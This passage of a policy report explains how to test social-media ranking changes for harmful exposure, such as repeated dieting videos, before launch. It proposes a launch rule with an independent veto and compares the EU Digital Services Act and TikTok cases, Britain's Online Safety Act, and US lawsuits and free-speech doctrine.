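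Even with automation, a company still has to decide who can stop a launch. EMARKETER cites a report by The Information that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority over decisions to delay launches.

### A launch rule with a real veto

A team could stop a harmful ranking change with a rule that sets the theme, user segment, measure and limit before the test begins. The limit could be the one from the earlier review example, a rise of no more than 0.5 percentage points among users whose feeds were over 10% dieting videos last month.

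The rule should require evidence that the rise is below the limit. Many teams ask only whether they found a significant rise, which makes tests with few people easier to pass because they rarely find one. The table compares the two approaches, assuming that individual users' shares typically differ from the average by 10 points.

| Segment members per ranker | Measured rise | Plausible range | Launch if there is no significant rise | Launch if the rise is clearly under 0.5 points |
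|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | −0.1 to 1.7 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | −0.2 to 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 0.2 to 0.4 | No | Yes |

A team following the usual approach would still launch the new ranker in the first row, even though it may have added 1.7 points of dieting content. In the last row, the team would block a change because a very large test detected a rise the company had already decided to tolerate.

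The limit should also apply to the total rise since a fixed date, so that small increases can't add up over several launches.

A reviewer outside the product team, whose pay doesn't depend on growth, must be able to veto the launch. The team holds the change until the results are in and the reviewer has answered. A senior executive may need the power to overrule the reviewer, but should have to do so in writing, with reasons and a date for checking the results again. After the launch, the team should keep measuring the vulnerable segment's exposure to harmful content and restore the old ranker automatically if exposure passes the limit.

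Safety changes need a different test. A team that wants to limit dieting videos should have to show that exposure falls and that recovery videos still reach the people who want them, but not that viewing time stays steady over the first two weeks. Sigerson and colleagues report that when Facebook began sending people only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the comparison group after a year. A company may still reject a safety change because of its effect on the business, but it should then record how much harm it is accepting and for whom.

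A veto delays some good changes, and a cautious reviewer may block too many, because people notice a harmful launch more readily than a useful one that never happened. The company can reduce the delay by running the exposure check automatically on every ranking change and calling in the reviewer only when a change fails. Setting the exposure limit is harder. If the company chooses both the limit and the list of themes it covers, it can set them so that no change ever fails, so clinicians and people who have lived with the harm should help set them.

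## What does the law require before launch?

European Union and British law require companies to assess the risks of some changes before making them. American law mostly deals with harm afterwards, in court. No law in any of the three places limits how many extra dieting videos a ranking change may show to a vulnerable user.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, Instagram and X. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators, reports that 25 services submitted risk assessments in the year to February 2026.

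Article 34 requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" from their services at least once a year. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the list of risks, which includes harm to minors, to public health and to people's physical and mental well-being. Illegal content is a separate item, so a company can't ignore dieting videos just because they are legal. The company must also consider how the design of its recommender system influences each risk, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

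A company must carry out a further assessment before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on these risks. The article doesn't define a critical impact. A new app clearly counts as a functionality, and a completely new ranker might, but few lawyers would say the same of each change to a weight. X changed the weight of its "not interested" button at least four times between August and December 2026. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, describes them more broadly in its guidance, as covering new functionalities "likely to have an impact", but the binding text still includes the word "critical".

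The company is the first to judge whether a change qualifies, and it may lack the evidence to judge well. For example, a slightly higher weight on viewing time looks minor until someone replays the feeds of people who watch a lot of dieting videos with the new weight applied.

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Prighter's copy lists eleven kinds of measure that a company may use, including testing and adapting its recommender system. A company can therefore choose other measures, provided they work. It must also consider how its measures affect fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression.

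Recital 90, part of the Act's introduction, adds that companies should test their assumptions with the groups most affected by the risks. Where appropriate, they should also involve independent experts and representatives of those groups. A review with clinicians and people recovering from eating disorders would fit this description. But recitals only help courts interpret a law, so a company that skipped the review wouldn't automatically break the Act.

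There is little official advice on how to test. Article 35 calls for a yearly report that includes best practices. In its second report, from July 2026, the Board warns that systems built to maximise engagement may amplify content that harms minors' mental health, but it describes what companies already do without endorsing any of it as even "good" practice. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) had already criticised the first edition's treatment of both risks and safeguards. The Board says it will try to identify best practices in later editions as experience builds up.

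### Who reads the assessments?

Companies must send their assessments to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where they are based. They must also pay for an independent audit every year, and publish both the audit and the assessments within three months of receiving the auditor's report. Assessments made before a launch follow the same yearly schedule, so if a company launches a feature just after publishing its reports, the public may wait about a year to read the assessment of that feature.

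Companies can black out confidential information, or details that would endanger users or security. They must justify each deletion to regulators and make it visible to readers, and the Commission may treat unjustified deletions as a breach. In the first round, TikTok and X blacked out blocks of text, while most other companies left no visible gaps, according to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*.

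The Act requires platforms to report the results of their risk assessments, but doesn't set a standard table for exposure by user segment. A report can look complete and still leave out the useful information, as KGI found when it compared Meta's and TikTok's published assessments with court documents.

### TikTok Lite

The Commission first enforced the duty to assess risks before launch in a case about a rewards scheme. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or TikTok's own currency (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*). The scheme was for adults, but the Commission also worried about minors.

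On 17 April the European Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment for the TikTok Lite Rewards programme, but TikTok didn't provide one. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. The case ended after 105 days, when the Commission announced in *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* that TikTok's promises were now legally binding. TikTok also promised not to launch a similar programme to get around the withdrawal.

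The case shows that the Commission can act quickly when a company skips the assessment. But it ended in commitments, without a ruling on what counts as a critical impact. The case was also easy to spot, because anyone in France or Spain could see the new app. A regulator wouldn't see a change in how heavily the existing app's recommender weights viewing time unless the company reported it or someone noticed the effects.

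### The findings of 6 November 2026

The Commission opened a broader investigation of TikTok in February 2024. Part of it led to preliminary findings on 6 November 2026 about the "rabbit hole effect" of the For You feed. Officials said they believed this was the world's first enforcement action to directly challenge a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

The investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. One official called this the "least harmful" category of content (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). These included "what I eat in a day" videos and "SkinnyTok", a trend about being thin. The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists, and obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. They said they hadn't needed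 the exact algorithm.

The Commission preliminarily concluded that TikTok hadn't properly assessed how its recommendations could lead users into rabbit holes, and that its safeguards weren't effective. Martin reports that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, so the complaint is partly about what TikTok did after noticing them.

The second conclusion covers TikTok's main remedies. The Commission found that dispersion, which spaces out similar videos, didn't reduce repetition enough, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation for the button's failure, which is that the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's request to see less of something. The TikTok user Kailey Stephen-Lane had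 made the same complaint about the button.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Ending the use of viewing time is the most drastic of these changes. It would weaken the feedback loop for someone like Ruth, who watches videos she wishes would go away. But likes and searches could still drive a loop, and TikTok would need a replacement signal that didn't reward clickbait.

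TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted its architecture and its commitment to safety. It also said it had a strong record of protecting its community and gave people "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (quoted in Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The claim about control conflicts with the Commission's finding about the "not interested" button. Researchers could settle this by having matched accounts press the button on dieting videos and counting how many more dieting videos they receive over several weeks.

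Outsiders can't yet check how the Commission ran its tests, because officials are keeping the methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. 20,000 videos would fill only a hundred evenings at two hundred videos an evening. That is enough to show that a feed can become very repetitive, but not to show how many Europeans have such a feed. TikTok's internal data could have shown this, depending on what the Commission asked for.

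Article 34 covers "foreseeable" harm as well as actual harm, so the Commission may not need to prove how common the problem is or that the feed made anyone ill. The dispute is mainly about whether TikTok examined a foreseeable risk carefully and whether its safeguards work. Uncertainty about whether the feed causes illness is therefore less of an obstacle here than it would be in a lawsuit by one injured user.

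TikTok can now read the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Board will also give its views. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission issued separate preliminary findings earlier in 2026, on addictive design in February and on the protection of minors in July. Officials acknowledged that other platforms also create rabbit holes and said they were looking beyond TikTok.

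### One rating for several risks

TikTok's 2025 assessment shows that a company can meet the duty to write a report without separately rating the risk of repeated exposure to concentrated content. Isola points out that TikTok's ratings, medium-high before safeguards and medium after them, cover a whole category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges, extended use and social comparison.

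A single rating can hide the same things as a single average. If TikTok had become better at removing dangerous challenges and worse at spacing out dieting videos, the category might still have been rated "Medium". The report discusses minors and adults separately, but it identifies minors by the age they declared. For adults, it attributes risks to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", which emphasizes the user's part in the feedback loop.

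Isola also found little information on what TikTok shows people after they watch a first video on a theme. The report doesn't cover how often similar videos follow, whether they become more extreme, or whether the sequence keeps people watching longer. TikTok could measure all three from its own records. It judges its user controls by how many people use them, which can't show whether the feed changes afterwards.

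### The proposed KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, a separate law for minors. It would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule.

The draft EU Kids Act has more than 40 articles. It includes binding design rules for social networks, video platforms, games, app stores and chatbots, as Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. News coverage has concentrated on the age limits. Children under 13 couldn't have social media accounts, and 13- and 14-year-olds could use only "mini accounts" run through a parent's account, for up to an hour a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Companies that break the law could face fines of up to 6% (Stanciuc,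 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*).

The Digital Services Act already requires platforms accessible to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to do this, including by adapting recommender systems to reduce children's exposure to harmful content. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark when enforcing this duty. The KIDS Act would turn some of this advice into law. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) points out that the Act would also add another layer to rules that already overlap.

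A ban on relying "solely" on engagement may change little if courts read it literally. A platform could then comply by adding a small term for predicted survey answers to its existing score. The rule would work better if it required a result, such as a limit on how often a theme is repeated to users who have said they want less of it. The rule also wouldn't help a 30-year-old recovering from anorexia. The proposal needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, so it could change considerably before it becomes law.

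### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires risk assessments in a broader range of cases than the European law does. Before making any "significant change" to a service's design or operation, a company must carry out a further risk assessment of that change. The duty covers changes to an existing service as well as new features, so it more clearly applies to a new ranker than the European wording does. Under guidance from Ofcom, the British regulator, an effect on a vulnerable group, such as children, is one sign that a change is significant.

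For a service that children are likely to use, the assessment must cover content harmful to children and consider each age group separately, as well as the role of algorithms. In its guidance, Ofcom also asks companies to consider cumulative harm, which can come from seeing harmful content repeatedly or from seeing content in harmful combinations. A careful company would therefore test sequences of posts as well as single posts.

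Companies can meet their duties by following the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice or by using other methods that achieve the same result. Under the code on illegal content, in force since March 2025, platforms that already test ranking changes on their users and have a significant risk of several kinds of illegal content should collect safety metrics during those tests. The metrics should show whether a change would expose people to more illegal content.

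This comes closer than anything in the European Act to specifying what engineers should record in an A/B test. But it concerns illegal content, so a team could follow it exactly and still miss a doubling of dieting videos, just as a team that counts only rule violations would.

The codes on protecting children, in force since July 2025, cover some legal content. Platforms with a significant risk of such content should keep posts that promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommendations. Large platforms where the risk is high enough should also let children tell the recommender system what they don't want to see.

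Ofcom has identified two kinds of harmful content that Parliament didn't name in the Act. "Body stigma" content shames or stigmatises body types or physical features, and depression content promotes hopelessness and despair. Ofcom expects platforms with a significant risk of either kind to make it less prominent in children's feeds.

These definitions cover some adjacent content. A video mocking fat people would probably count as body stigma. But the woman cooking salmon doesn't shame anyone, and a sad song about a break-up doesn't necessarily promote despair. The rules on individual posts would allow all such videos, though sixty of them in one evening could still matter for the assessment of cumulative harm.

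In June 2025, Ofcom proposed further measures, including one that would keep possibly illegal posts out of recommendations until moderators had checked them. This would slow the spread of a dangerous post, but it wouldn't limit repeated recommendations of permitted posts.

Adults get less protection. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make platforms address legal content that is harmful to adults, partly because critics feared it would lead companies to suppress lawful speech. The largest platforms must instead offer adults tools to reduce their exposure to some content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. These tools are optional, so many people who would benefit may never switch them on.

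Companies must keep written records of their assessments, and Ofcom can demand these records. The Act also requires certain categories of large service to send Ofcom their assessments and publish summaries. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

US federal law has no general requirement that companies test a feed for harm before changing it. Companies can still be liable if a court finds that they designed a product carelessly or misled people about its safety.

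Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their apps and awarded a young woman, known in court as K.G.M., a total of $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer-protection law. That case was largely about sexual exploitation and misleading claims about safety, so it provides less guidance on ranking.

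The Los Angeles case concerned features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and recommendations. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so the court told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content. The verdict supports the idea that a company can be liable for how it delivers content. But it doesn't set a limit on how many permitted dieting videos a platform can show someone, and one jury's decision doesn't bind other courts.

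Settlements can change feeds more directly. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that sets new limits on minors' accounts, and in December Instagram let American teenagers opt out of its algorithm under a legal settlement. TikTok also settled a case in Alabama, but European officials told reporters that the agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case. Other claims continue, including New York's allegation that TikTok gave some users a placebo version of its reset tool.

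Lawsuits have revealed a lot about how companies test their products. Instagram's survey of bad experiences and TikTok's 5% limit on lost viewing time both became public through court documents. But this evidence emerged years after the companies made their decisions. The threat of disclosure may also discourage research, because a company that measures harm creates a document that someone can use against it. A duty to test would reduce the incentive to avoid measuring harm, because companies would be penalized for failing to do so.

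### The Kids Online Safety Act

Congress has for years considered a federal "duty of care" towards minors, the central provision of the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. Senators reintroduced it in May 2025. A House version from December 2025 left out the duty of care.

The Senate version would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing features to prevent listed harms to minors, including eating disorders and suicidal behaviour. Minors could opt out of personalised recommendations. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly American users would have to publish a yearly report on risks to minors, based on an independent audit.

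The bill would give a company a strong reason to test a new ranker, because a good test would help show that the company had taken reasonable care. It wouldn't prescribe the test, and it would cover only minors. Critics fear that the duty of care, more than any other part of the bill, would lead companies to hide lawful posts, including ones that help teenagers.

### Is a recommendation speech?

The main legal objection in the United States is that choosing what to recommend is a form of speech. The First Amendment generally stops the government from overruling a newspaper editor's choice of front-page stories. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to platforms that arrange posts according to their own content standards.

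The court did not decide how to treat an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no standards of its own. A feed that shows Ruth more dieting videos because she watched the last ones is closer to that kind of algorithm than to an editor's front page. But real feeds use both behaviour and standards. X, for example, scores posts by predicting users' behaviour, then applies the company's rules in a visibility check.

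Treating recommendations as a platform's own speech can help the platform challenge regulation, but it can also expose it to lawsuits from users. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, died after trying a choking challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect the company from the lawsuit over her death. In 2025 another appeals court held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's ranking, because it treated ranking as part of publishing other people's posts.

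A 2022 California law required companies to assess, before offering a new feature that children were likely to use, whether its design could expose children to harmful content. In August 2024 an appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies form and report opinions about which content was harmful. A US law modeled on Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act could face the same objection.

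Rules about how a feed works have had more success in court. In September 2025 the same court largely refused to block another California law, which restricts personalised feeds for minors unless their parents agree. A ban on using viewing time to personalise feeds would apply to videos on every subject, so it is easier to defend than a limit on dieting videos. It is also less precise, because it would affect recommendations that pose no risk to Ruth.

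A limit on repetition could avoid some of this problem if it applied to every theme. For example, a law might cap each theme at a fifth of a minor's recommendations unless the minor chose otherwise. The government wouldn't have to decide which themes were harmful, although someone would still have to decide how to separate one theme from another.

The objection also has merit outside American law. A company facing a large fine may suppress every video about eating disorders, including the recovery videos that Leila values. European officials stress that their case isn't about removing content, and a post that the feed stops recommending stays available to anyone who searches for it. But TikTok creators depend heavily on recommendations to find viewers, so a recovery video can lose most of its audience when the feed stops recommending it.

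### The same change under three legal systems

The three systems differ in what they make a company examine and in who learns the answer.

| | European Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment before launch? | A functionality likely to have a critical impact on risk | A significant change to design or operation | No general federal requirement |
| Must the company test the ranking? | Only if it needs to in order to assess the risk or make its safeguards effective | The code asks for safety measures in existing tests, but only for illegal content | No, though a test may help its defence in court |
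| Whom do the rules on legal content protect? | Minors and adults | Mainly children | Mostly minors, through lawsuits and settlements |
| Who sees the results? | The Commission and a national regulator, then the public in an edited version | Ofcom on request, with published summaries from some large services | Often nobody outside the company, unless a court case reveals them |

The ranking change described earlier doubled dieting videos for 2% of users while the average fell slightly. In the EU, a company that looked only at the average could conclude that the change had no critical impact and launch it without a special assessment. The yearly assessment should still cover the effect, but possibly not until a year after launch. In Britain, the company would find it harder to call the change insignificant if many of the 2% were children, but it could still assess the change badly by measuring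 only illegal content. In the United States, it could launch without any assessment, and Ruth's family might learn about the test years later from a court filing.

Even when a European or British company assesses the change, it doesn't need a regulator's approval to launch. It also chooses the themes, the segments and the size of the test. A regulator could narrow those choices without seeing the algorithm by requiring every assessment of a new ranker to report the change in exposure for the top 1% of users on each listed theme, with the margin of error.
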